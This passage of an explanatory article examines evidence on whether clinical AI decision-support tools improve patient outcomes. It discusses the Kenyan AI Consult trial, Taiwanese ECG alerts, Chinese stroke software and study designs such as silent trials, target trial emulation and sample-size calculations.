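The 2025 figures help explain how notes could improve while patients fared about the same. Raters judged that more than half of the visits without AI Consult contained a treatment error, yet in the trial about 98% of patients in the same network went two weeks without a treatment failure. Most such errors evidently do no visible harm in that time. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's investigators, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people who come to a clinic have illnesses that pass by themselves, so even much better reasoning by the clinician may change few outcomes. Two weeks is also too short to see the effects of treating high blood pressure or diabetes.

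### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, and the AI group had eight more failures. In the main analysis, which adjusted for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were instead lower with the tool, at 0.77 times those without it. The interval around that ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.13).

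The likeliest reason is that the two groups saw their patients in different places. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 of the patients were in the control group and 90 in the AI group. At Kawangware the figures were 24 and 329, and at Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 401 and 1,088. If patients at some clinics are more likely to have a treatment failure whoever treats them, the raw comparison is partly a comparison of neighbourhoods. An example with the real patient numbers from two clinics and invented failure rates shows how this can reverse a result:

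| Clinic | Patients without AI | Failure rate | Patients with AI | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 4% | 1,088 | 3% |
| Pipeline | 585 | 1% | 90 | 0.75% |
| Both together | 986 | 2.2% | 1,178 | 2.8% |

In this example the tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because most of the patients it was used for attended the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic.

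The clinics probably differ. Korom's team found that error rates varied notably between clinics, and in 2025 Penda divided its clinicians separately within each clinic because the clinics serve different populations. The trial's investigators describe assigning officers in blocks of four, six or eight, but do not mention balancing the groups within each clinic. They also don't comment on the reversal. The groups did have similar ages, sexes and diagnoses, as the investigators report, but this doesn't show that they had similar risks of treatment failure.

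The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is not very solid. It depends on a statistical model that accounts for differences among 103 clinicians and 16 clinics using only 196 failures, fewer than two per clinician. The investigators also report that the estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average across clinics.

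### "A 23% decrease"

NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and added that the decrease was not statistically significant because there were so few failures. The 23% comes from the odds ratio (1 − 0.77 = 0.23). A reader would naturally assume that fewer patients in the AI group had a treatment failure, but slightly more did. Like the coverage of the Swedish mammography trial, the wording also presents an uncertain estimate as a fact, since the result is compatible with odds of failure anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher with the tool.

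Agweyu's team estimated that there were five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A fair headline would have been that AI Consult improved clinicians' notes and may have prevented a few treatment failures per 1,000 patients, or none.

Reporting that AI "failed to help patients" would have been just as misleading. The investigators had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. A halving corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.5, just outside the confidence interval, so a benefit that large is unlikely. Reductions of a tenth or a quarter are well inside the interval and remain plausible. The investigators call this "bounded inference". Bilal Mateen, a senior investigator, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

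The evidence leans towards a small benefit. The 2025 telephone survey also found five fewer patients per 1,000 doing badly, though it asked a different question and reached only a minority of patients. Neither result is statistically significant, but they come from separate groups of patients and both suggest a benefit.

That evidence may be enough for a clinic manager, because a cheap tool with no sign of serious harm doesn't need as much proof as an expensive or dangerous one. The language model cost about 4 cents per patient. If it does prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, each costs $8 to prevent, not counting the cost of setting up and running the system. Clinicians with the tool also spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, although this finding came from an unplanned analysis.

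### A thousand red alerts

AI Consult's advice was mostly good, but clinicians often didn't follow it fully. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind. It judged the advice in 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel then judged that 716 of the 1,000 clinicians' responses were not clinically justified. Only 232 clinicians had rejected the advice altogether, so at least 484 of these responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it. In a typical case, the clinician may have changed the diagnosis but left the wrong drug on the prescription.

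Some of the reasons are practical. While designing the tool, Penda found that clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient before an alert arrived, and felt awkward about reversing it. Others wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. A busy clinician might also reasonably skim recommendations that don't seem helpful. Vyonne Njeri, whose alert led to the infant's heart diagnosis, told NPR that she finds about half of them helpful, though they are seldom wrong.

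Clinicians can learn to use the alerts more. In Penda's 2025 rollout, the software showed its alerts to some clinicians and only logged them for others. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches and told each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the month before this campaign, which could have been due to chance, and 13% after it began.

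In the trial, by contrast, clinicians got no extra incentives to use the tool. The trial is therefore a good test of simply switching the software on, but a weaker test of combining it with coaching, which might do more for patients. It also took place in a network with regular audits and a low rate of treatment failure, where there was less to improve than in many public clinics.

### A warning from heart tracings

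Two trials in hospitals found clear benefits. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the first, which tested software that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The trial randomised 15,965 patients in Taiwan, all under the care of the same 39 physicians. When a patient in the intervention group scored above the 95th percentile of a general reference group, the software sent the physician a warning. About one in ten patients scored that high, since people in hospital are sicker than average. The warning contained no diagnosis or treatment recommendation. According to The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events*, physicians were told that the ECG indicated a high risk of mortality and were asked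 to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions".

Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. That is roughly 56 fewer deaths, or one for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients died during follow-up, was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99. Death is a firm outcome because no rater has to judge it. As one would expect, the benefit appeared mainly among patients with high-risk tracings, who received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group.

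There are still reasons to want a second trial. The upper end of the confidence interval is almost 1, so a few more deaths in the intervention group would have made the result non-significant. Luck probably exaggerated the most dramatic finding, that cardiac deaths among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, because almost no treatment in medicine prevents nine deaths in ten. If a tenth of each group was at high risk, there were about 19 of these deaths in the control group and 2 in the intervention group, a difference that would account for only about a third of the total reduction. The rest would have to come from other causes. This is possible, because high-risk tracings in the control group also predicted deaths from sepsis and cancer, and the software seems to recognise very sick patients in general. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully worked out how the alerts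 reduced deaths.

The same physicians treated both groups, which could have biased the result in either direction. The alerts may have made physicians more watchful with control patients too, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. But if physicians moved attention or intensive care beds to patients with an alert, some control patients may have received less care than they would have in a hospital without the software, and the trial would overstate the benefit. Some of the investigators may also gain financially if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the software.

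A similar tool had no such effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a randomised trial of software that looks for a weakly pumping heart. Physicians ordered heart ultrasounds for 17.1% of patients in the intervention group and 17.3% in the control group. Deaths within 30 days were also almost identical, at 4.3% and 4.5%. The alerts did not lead to more scans, so a reduction in deaths would have been surprising.

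### Preventing a second stroke

The other favourable trial is GOLDEN BRIDGE II, which Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues (2026) reported in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*. It enrolled 21,603 patients at 77 Chinese hospitals within a week of an ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery. At 38 of them, chosen at random, software analysed brain scans, classified the likely cause of the stroke and recommended treatments from the guidelines. The other 39 hospitals gave usual care.

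Within three months, 2.9% of patients in the hospitals with the software had a new stroke, a heart attack or a death from vascular disease, compared with 3.9% in the others (hazard ratio 0.74, confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). This is about one event prevented for every 95 patients. After a year, the rates were 4.0% and 5.5%. The groups did not differ significantly in disability, deaths from all causes, or bleeding, the main danger of drugs that prevent clots.

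The benefit is surprisingly large compared with the change in care. Patients received 91.4% of the recommended items of care with the software and 89.8% without it. With between seven and eight items per patient, that comes to about 12 extra items and about one fewer vascular event for every 100 patients. One would expect slightly wider use of standard drugs to prevent fewer events over three months. The software may have improved something that the checklist doesn't record, such as matching the drug to the cause of the stroke. Or the hospitals that got it may have been somewhat better to begin with, since randomizing 77 hospitals is less likely to produce balanced groups than randomizing 21,603 patients individually. According to BMJ Group, the investigators caution that differences between hospitals in patterns of care and in later outpatient treatment might have affected the findings.

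Hospital staff also knew whether they had the software. The trial protocol by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describes the intervention as "multifaceted", and physicians received training along with the program. The result therefore reflects the whole intervention, as the 2025 result at Penda reflected AI Consult plus coaching.

In May 2025, NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) covered an earlier conference presentation of the trial, in which the software also reduced deaths from any cause after a year, from 3.5% to 3.0% (P < 0.001). The journal article ten months later reported no significant difference in deaths, so only the conference version supports citing this trial as evidence that AI saves lives after a stroke. The estimate for the main outcome also became slightly more cautious, moving from 0.71 to 0.74. Both changes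 would be expected if the later analysis made fuller allowance for the similarity of patients within a hospital, though neither report gives the reason.

### What the successful tools had in common

The ratios from the Taiwanese and Chinese trials are hazard ratios and the Kenyan one is an odds ratio, but with outcomes this rare the two are nearly interchangeable:

| Trial | Patients analysed | Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
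|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, AI Consult | 9,347 | Treatment failure, 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Taiwan, ECG alert | 15,965 | Death, 90 days | 4.3% | 3.6% | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| China, stroke software | 21,603 | New vascular event, 3 months | 3.9% | 2.9% | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |

The three estimates are close together, with the Kenyan one between the other two. The hospital trials had more patients and a higher rate of bad outcomes, so they counted more than three times as many events, and their intervals are narrower and exclude 1. The Kenyan result is also the only one in which the raw and adjusted figures disagree, which is a good reason to trust it less.

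But a real difference is plausible because the settings differ. The patients in Taiwan and China were already in hospital with a substantial risk of dying or having another stroke, while a clinic in Nairobi sees mostly fevers, coughs and stomach complaints. Both hospital tools also had a narrow job, and staff could act on the output at once by moving a patient to intensive care or starting a drug that earlier trials had shown to work. Hospitals in China also had room to improve, since Yuan, Fonarow and colleagues had described their adherence to proven stroke care as limited. A neurologist who rated the GOLDEN BRIDGE II paper for an American journal-reading service expected such a system to help most where adherence is poor or care varies a lot. If that is right, hospitals that already follow the guidelines closely would gain less.

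Speeding up a treatment that already reaches the right patients seems less likely to improve outcomes. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* looked back at patients who had a procedure to remove a clot from the brain. At smaller stroke centres, the time from the scan to the start of the procedure fell from 120 minutes to 99 after doctors began using AI. Patients' recovery did not differ significantly. This was a registry study without randomisation, and with about 900 patients it could have missed a modest benefit. Saving 21 minutes may also be too little to matter for most of them.

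Developers were also linked to the evaluation in the favourable trials. The investigators in Taiwan built the model they tested, and a Beijing technology company was among the funders of the Chinese trial. The Kenyan trial was more independent, with money from the Gates Foundation and outcome data from staff outside Penda, but two of its authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda free computing credits and advice. In the older reminder trials, developers who tested their own software reported success far more often than outsiders did. People who built a tool tend to install it carefully and know which hospitals will use it well, so this difference isn't evidence of bad conduct. A hospital that buys the tool later may not have that help.

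### The wider record

Trials with outcomes like these are recent. When the Taiwanese result appeared in 2024, Topol wrote in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that he had just reviewed all 88 published randomised trials of medical AI, and that none had reducing deaths as its main goal. Two years later, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, found only one randomised trial in its field whose main result was a mortality benefit, the Taiwanese trial.

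The 2026 reviews describe the same pattern in other specialties. In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, Ong, Johnson and Leeson found 31 randomised trials with almost 1.7 million patients. The AI significantly improved the main outcome in 22 of them (71%), but that outcome was mostly a process measure. Only seven trials had a low risk of bias, and about two thirds followed patients for less than a year. In the pooled results, software that helps doctors interpret images reduced major cardiovascular events (risk ratio 0.74, interval 0.58 to 0.96). Those numbers are almost the same as GOLDEN BRIDGE II's, so the pooled figure probably comes largely from that one trial and shouldn't count as separate support for it. Ong and colleagues rated their certainty in all the pooled results as low or very low.

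Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. In eight, the tool improved at least one process measure, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was getting worse. In two, the tool reduced deaths; one was a sepsis prediction model and the other an early-warning system. Half of the trials tested older kinds of decision support rather than AI. The sepsis trial suggests that the idea of predicting sepsis is sound, even though Epic's widely used program had poor accuracy in Michigan.

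Most products on the market have no such trial. Lunde (2026) searched for evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, 12 had results posted in a trial registry, and 3 had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

The count of three in 1,357 devices is probably too low. Lunde matched products to trials through databases, which misses trials that don't name the product or are registered elsewhere. The count also leaves out tools that never needed American clearance, such as AI Consult, which Kenya's regulator considered outside its remit. Many cleared devices only measure something or sharpen an image, so they don't need a trial of patient outcomes. But even if the true figure were ten times as high, about 98% of the devices would still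 have no outcome evidence. Lunde attributes the lack of evidence partly to a clearance route that lets a company argue that its device is similar to an earlier product. A company that can sell its device without a trial has little reason to run one that might find no benefit.

### Unpublished trials

Readers of the medical literature see a favourable sample of trials, because investigators and journals publish successes more readily. Suppose researchers run 100 trials, 20 of them on tools that help patients. If the trials have an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, 16 of these succeed. Another 2 of the 80 useless tools will appear to help by chance. If all 18 successes are published but only a third of the other trials are, readers will find 45 trials, 40% of them favourable, although only 18% of all the trials were.

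In this example most of the published successes are still real (16 of 18). Publication bias therefore distorts tallies, such as the 71% in cardiology, more than it distorts a single large trial whose investigators registered their main outcome in advance, as those in Taiwan and China did. It matters more for small trials and secondary outcomes, where investigators have more freedom to choose what to report. Ong and colleagues had too few trials to test for publication bias. Only 12 of the 34 registered trials that Lunde found had posted results, which hints at publication bias, but some of the others may still have been running.

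### No evidence of benefit and evidence of no benefit

"No evidence of benefit" can describe both a device that nobody has tested and one that failed a good test, although a hospital should treat them very differently. A trial is evidence of no useful benefit if its confidence interval excludes every benefit large enough to matter. If the interval includes such a benefit, the device may still be useful.

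The benefit a tool needs to provide depends on its cost and the harm it might do. If AI Consult prevented only one treatment failure per 1,000 patients, each failure prevented would cost about $40 in language model fees, which many health services would gladly pay. The trial's interval easily includes a benefit of that size, so the result gives a clinic no reason to remove the tool. The evidence is less favorable for the software that looks for weakly pumping hearts. Its hazard ratio for death was 1.00, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.17, which just excludes a cut in deaths as large as the 17% in the Taiwanese trial. That is fairly good evidence that this tool did not reduce early deaths by that much, though a smaller effect remains possible. The large American studies of computer-aided mammography came closer still to showing no benefit.

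More than 1,300 of the cleared devices have no interval to look at, so a buyer has to start from how often similar tools succeeded in trials. The intensive care record, in which two of ten tools reduced deaths, is about the best guide available. Many of those trials were too small to detect a modest effect, so some of the other eight tools may also help. But researchers tend to choose promising tools for trials, so an ordinary product would probably do worse than those ten.

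## Study designs that can credit a tool with a benefit

To credit a tool with a benefit, researchers need to estimate how the same patients would have done without it. They compare patients whose doctors used the tool with patients in the same hospital a year earlier, patients whose doctors ignored the tool, or a group chosen at random. The choice of comparison group also determines what "without it" means, which doctors argued about for years after a computer program from Leeds seemed to halve the rate of perforated appendixes.

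### The Leeds program in eight hospitals

In the 1971 study at the General Infirmary in Leeds, the surgeons never saw the program's diagnoses. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, offered them to more than 250 doctors in eight English hospitals. The first doctor to see a patient, usually a junior one, filled in a form that prompted for particular symptoms and signs. A small computer compared the answers with records of 6,000 earlier patients and worked out the likeliest diagnoses. The researchers compared 12,662 patients from the two-year test period with 4,075 from about a year before it:

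| | Before | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Appendix already perforated at surgery | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Serious errors of management | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

A perforated appendix can spread infection through the abdomen, so the drop in perforations in the second row is a real gain for patients. Patients with appendicitis also reached surgery sooner, and operations that found nothing wrong fell from 313 a year to 174. The fall in deaths could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.34).

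The program's top diagnosis was right in 68% of the cases that doctors ran through it, compared with 92% in the original study in 1971, where more experienced doctors had examined the patients.

The comparison would also credit the program with the effects of anything else that changed after the first year. Adams and colleagues found that patients' ages and diagnoses were similar in the two periods, with appendicitis in about 12% of patients before and 13% afterwards, so an influx of mild cases can't explain the improvement. Doctors may still have taken more care because they knew that researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect).

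To find out which part of the package was working, the team divided 112 doctors at four of the hospitals into groups that got the paper form alone, the form with the computer, the form with reports on their own performance, or all three. The form alone raised correct first diagnoses from 45.7% to 56.7%. Adding the computer raised them to 64.8%, and with all three, every hospital reached at least 68%. The form alone therefore accounted for about 11 of the 19 points gained with the form and computer together.

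Sutton (1989) concluded in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* that much of the effect came from the forms and some from the feedback, and that future work should concentrate on those. Sutton's *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989) tested two versions of the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The programs were right in 48% to 62% of cases and the clinicians in 65%. These figures make it unlikely that the computer produced most of the gain, although software less accurate than its users can still help them if it makes different mistakes.

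In *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (1991), De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam studied 12,506 patients at two English hospitals. Doctors with forms and the computer's diagnoses did better than doctors with forms alone. But doctors with forms and a computer teaching package did at least as well, so the benefit may have come more from training doctors than from advising them on particular patients. In 1992 Wellwood and colleagues traced almost all of the benefit to better recognition of non-specific pain, which needs no operation.

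The computer probably contributed something. At some hospitals, the rates of needless surgery and perforation drifted back towards their old levels when the computer was unavailable, even though doctors were still filling in the forms. No randomised trial settled the matter, and interest faded. Clyma and Lancaster (1993) report in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* that seven health districts in north-west England tried the system in 1987 and only two still used it routinely a year later.

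The 1986 study is good evidence that the whole package improved care, but much weaker evidence that the computer did. AI Consult raises the same problem because it prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, which a paper form can also do. The Kenyan trial compared the software switched on with the software switched off, which suits a clinic deciding whether to turn it on. To show that the language model itself improved care, a trial would have to give the control group a good checklist.

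### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, software processes data from real patients as they arrive, but the people treating them don't see its output. The 1971 Leeds study was an early example. Silent trials show how accurate the tool is on a hospital's own patients and how many alerts it would send each day. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that these trials also capture the local mix of cases, equipment and working habits, which old training data may miss.

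A silent trial can't show a benefit, because nobody acts on the software's output. But it can put an upper limit on the benefit before a hospital turns on the alerts, by showing what clinicians do unprompted for the patients the software would have flagged. If they already treat 95 of every 100 such patients in time, an alert can help at most the other 5.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported statistics such as the area under the curve, but far fewer took the opportunity to check the software's output against what clinicians established about the patients. No formal guidelines exist for running silent trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write some, warns in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that a tool that works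 in one hospital may not work in another. She wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. That seems reasonable, since they are cheap and put no patient at risk.

### Before and after

Hospitals most often judge a tool by comparing results before and after they install it. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* describes such a study at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. A score computed from each patient's record triggered an alert to a rapid response team when the patient reached the highest risk level. The share of high-risk patients' stays that the teams attended rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and mortality fell substantially.

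The first change is convincing, since the notifications went straight to the teams. The fall in deaths is harder to attribute to the tool. If better treatment is already lowering the death rate in a group of hospitals by 0.1 percentage points a year, comparing the two years before a tool arrives with the two years after will show a fall of 0.2 points even if the tool does nothing.

An interrupted time series uses many measurements, often monthly, to estimate the existing trend, then checks for a jump or bend when the tool arrives. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* applied the method to deaths in English hospitals that had introduced sepsis alerts. The method can't separate the alert's effect from that of anything else that began in the same month, such as the training campaign that usually comes with new software. The method works best when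 several hospitals start at different times, because another cause is unlikely to follow the same timetable.

### Records that imitate a trial

When a hospital has already installed a tool, researchers can sometimes use the hospital's records to emulate a randomised trial. They write a protocol for the ideal trial, called the target trial, including who would be eligible and when follow-up would start, and then match each element as closely as the data allow. In *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues list 21 items that such a study should report. They explain that the method should remove errors caused by misuse of the data but not those caused by the data's limits, above all unrecorded differences between the groups.

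*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study, followed 2,906 hospital patients for whom the prediction software had raised an alert. Patients whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours formed the AI-guided group, and the rest formed the usual care group. Cardiac arrest followed in 1.06% of the AI-guided group and 2.07% of the usual care group.

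The groups formed after the alert, so a patient whose heart stopped an hour later, before anyone came, would by that definition belong to usual care. The percentages correspond to about 15 arrests in the AI-guided group and 31 in the other. If about 15 of the 31 happened before anyone responded, they would explain the whole difference. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because patients have to survive for a while to enter the AI-guided group. A target trial would assign patients to groups and begin follow-up at the alert.

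Even when a study times follow-up correctly, clinicians respond to some patients and not others for reasons that the record may not show. They may respond faster to the sickest patients, which makes the tool look worse than it is, or give less attention to patients who are expected to die regardless of treatment, which makes it look better.

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection* reports comparisons by random assignment and by actual use. Researchers randomly assigned general practices to receive an AI stethoscope, which analyses heart sounds for signs of disease, or to carry on as usual. An intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as assigned whether or not they used the tool, found no increase in the detection of heart failure (rate ratio 0.94, interval 0.86 to 1.02). But use of the stethoscope was associated with significantly more detection.

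Doctors probably used the stethoscope when they already suspected heart trouble, so those patients would have had more diagnoses anyway. The stethoscope may also have helped a little, but too rarely for the benefit to show up across a whole practice. The 972 clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations in a year, about 13 each. A health service deciding whether to buy the device should go by the randomised result, because it can't make doctors use the stethoscopes it buys.

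Imitated trials do much better for drugs. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* compared 107 imitations with the trials they copied. The correlation between their results was 0.59 overall and 0.83 among the 63 pairs whose designs matched most closely. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss used insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) notes that success depended on whether the claims data could supply every element of the protocol, not on the choice of statistical method.

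Trials of software are harder to imitate with existing records than trials of drugs. Pharmacies record every prescription, but few hospital systems record whether a doctor read an alert. Hospitals also tend to switch a tool on for everyone at once, which leaves no similar untreated patients for comparison. When there is no real trial to check an imitation against, *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* treats the result as a hypothesis to confirm.

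### Letting chance decide

Randomising individual patients gives the most information per patient. It suits tools that act on one patient at a time and teach the clinician little, such as the warning from heart tracings in Taiwan.

If a trial randomises patients and the LLM explains its advice, clinicians will also use what they learn from it on patients in the control group. Researchers call this contamination. It makes the groups more alike, so the benefit looks smaller. Randomising clinicians, as the Kenyan trial did, avoids most of it, though colleagues in the same clinic still talk to each other about what they learn. In that trial, an error in the record system also gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult for a while. Randomising whole hospitals avoids even more contamination, but the groups are less likely to be balanced.

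In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital eventually gets the tool, in random order. At any time, the hospitals still waiting serve as the control group. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* is the protocol for such a trial at four Korean hospitals. It describes the earlier Korean study's result as suggestive but nonrandomised. The last patients entered the trial in March 2026, and the investigators expect to submit the first results in 2027.

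In this design, the tool becomes more common over time, so other improvements during the same months can look like effects of the tool. The analysis has to adjust for time, and four hospitals provide little information for that adjustment.

The review *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* describes a larger example. Sixteen American community hospitals introduced pneumonia-management software in stages, and researchers followed 6,848 patients. The odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower after the hospitals introduced the software (odds ratio 0.62, interval 0.49 to 0.79). Yet prescribing in line with guidelines rose only from 83.5% to 90.2%, and patients got their first antibiotic eight minutes sooner. As with the Chinese stroke software, the benefit looks large relative to the change in care.

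One possible reason is that the software led doctors to diagnose pneumonia in milder cases. The share of patients treated without admission rose from 29.2% to 46.9%, which could mean that doctors were sending home people who didn't need to be admitted, or that the patients counted were less sick. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, which reduces this worry but may not remove it. The review calls the trial "cluster-controlled" rather than randomised, and if managers chose the order in which hospitals started, the best-prepared ones may have started first.

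A non-inferiority trial suits a tool that saves labour, as in the Swedish mammography trial. Its conclusion depends on a margin that the researchers have to justify. Small losses can also accumulate over successive trials. If a health service replaces its software three times and each version is 10% worse than the last, every version could pass a test against its predecessor with a 20% margin, but the final one would be 33% worse than the original (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33). Researchers can prevent this by comparing new tools with the original standard from time to time. Careless conduct also favours the new tool in these trials, because missing data and clinicians who ignore their assignment make the groups look alike.

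Record systems now make randomisation easy. In Kenya, the login determined whether a clinician saw AI Consult, so nobody had to distribute anything. Records can also supply some outcomes. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) describes a cluster-randomised trial in which LLMs measured the quality of sepsis care in near real time, a job that hospitals usually do by hand. Records work well for deaths in hospital and readmissions, but they miss patients who go elsewhere or get better at home, so the Kenyan team telephoned patients.

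Not every claim needs the most demanding design:

| Claim | Least demanding design that supports it |
|---|---|
| The tool is accurate on this hospital's patients | Silent running, with the output checked against confirmed diagnoses |
| Clinicians judge cases better with the tool | Randomised experiment on written cases |
| A package of software, forms and training improved care | Interrupted time series at several hospitals with different start dates |
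| The software, and not the forms or training, made the difference | Randomised trial whose control group also gets the forms and training |
| The tool changes what clinicians do | Randomised trial of clinicians with a process measure |
| The tool can replace one of two readers | Non-inferiority trial with a margin fixed in advance |
| The tool prevents deaths or complications | Randomised trial that counts them, or one that counts use of a treatment already proved to prevent them |

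### How many patients

The number of patients a trial needs depends mostly on how small a difference it has to detect. Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect that is really there, and investigators usually aim for 80%. If *p*₁ is the risk without the tool and *p*₂ the risk with it, then for 80% power and the usual 0.05 threshold

patients per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

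| Risk without the tool | Risk with the tool | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 2.0% | 1.8% | 73,000 |
| 20% | 15% | 900 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs, because the formula squares the difference. Both the second and fourth rows show the outcome falling by a quarter, but the trial in the fourth row needs only a twelfth as many patients because the outcome is ten times as common.

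The formula assumes that each patient provides separate information. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so a trial that randomises clinicians learns less from each one. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this similarity, from 0 for none to 1 for identical outcomes. With *m* patients per clinician, the trial has to be larger by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC.

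Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies an ICC of about 0.0056. Even an ICC this small raises a sample size of 10,800 patients per group to 16,200, and one of 73,000 to about 110,000.

Bilal Mateen's figure of 139,000 people for a trial that could detect a meaningful difference is in line with this. NPR does not report what difference he had in mind. With a factor of 1.5, the formula gives a total of 139,000 people to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.75%, or one failure prevented for every 400 patients.

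Running the same trial for longer would not have worked without more clinicians, about 1,500 of them for 139,000 patients. The Kenyan clinics enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, so they could have enrolled 139,000 in a little over three years. But with the same 103 clinicians, each would have had about 1,350 patients, and the factor would have risen from 1.5 to 8.6. If the planners' assumption about similarity was right, no number of patients from those 103 clinicians would have given an 80% chance of detecting even a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%.

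### What AI adds to the difficulty

A drug stays the same during a trial and for decades afterwards, but AI models change. The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its results came out on 26 June 2026, more than 11 months after the last patient had enrolled, and by then OpenAI had released stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues therefore call their findings a "temporal benchmark".

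How well an old result applies today depends on what limited the benefit. In Kenya, most of the advice was already sound but clinicians seldom followed it fully, so the result is probably still quite informative about newer models in the same software. If the advice had often been wrong, the result would have become outdated much faster.

Investigators can freeze the model for the length of a study, which gives a clear answer about a version that may soon be obsolete. Or they can test access to a service, such as AI Consult, and let the developer update the model under rules written in advance, with a log of which version was used for each patient. The second approach is closer to what a clinic buys, but it needs a safeguard against updates that make the advice worse. For instance, each new version could first run without clinicians seeing its output.

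LLMs can also give different answers to the same question, so a trial tests a range of advice. The Kenyan team used fixed instructions, worked examples and a setting that makes the model's wording less random, which reduced this variation but didn't remove it. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous, a trial of 10,000 patients may contain about ten such answers, and investigators can find them only if they have stored every output.

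Contamination is worse with AI than with most treatments, because control clinicians may have a chatbot on their own phones. Suppose a tool would cut failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, but private chatbots and habits learned from the tool lower the control group's rate to 1.75%. The trial then needs about 40,000 patients per group instead of 10,800. The smaller difference may still be the relevant one for a clinic buying new software. If most clinicians already consult a chatbot, the clinic needs to know how much the software adds to that, and the benefit may well be small.

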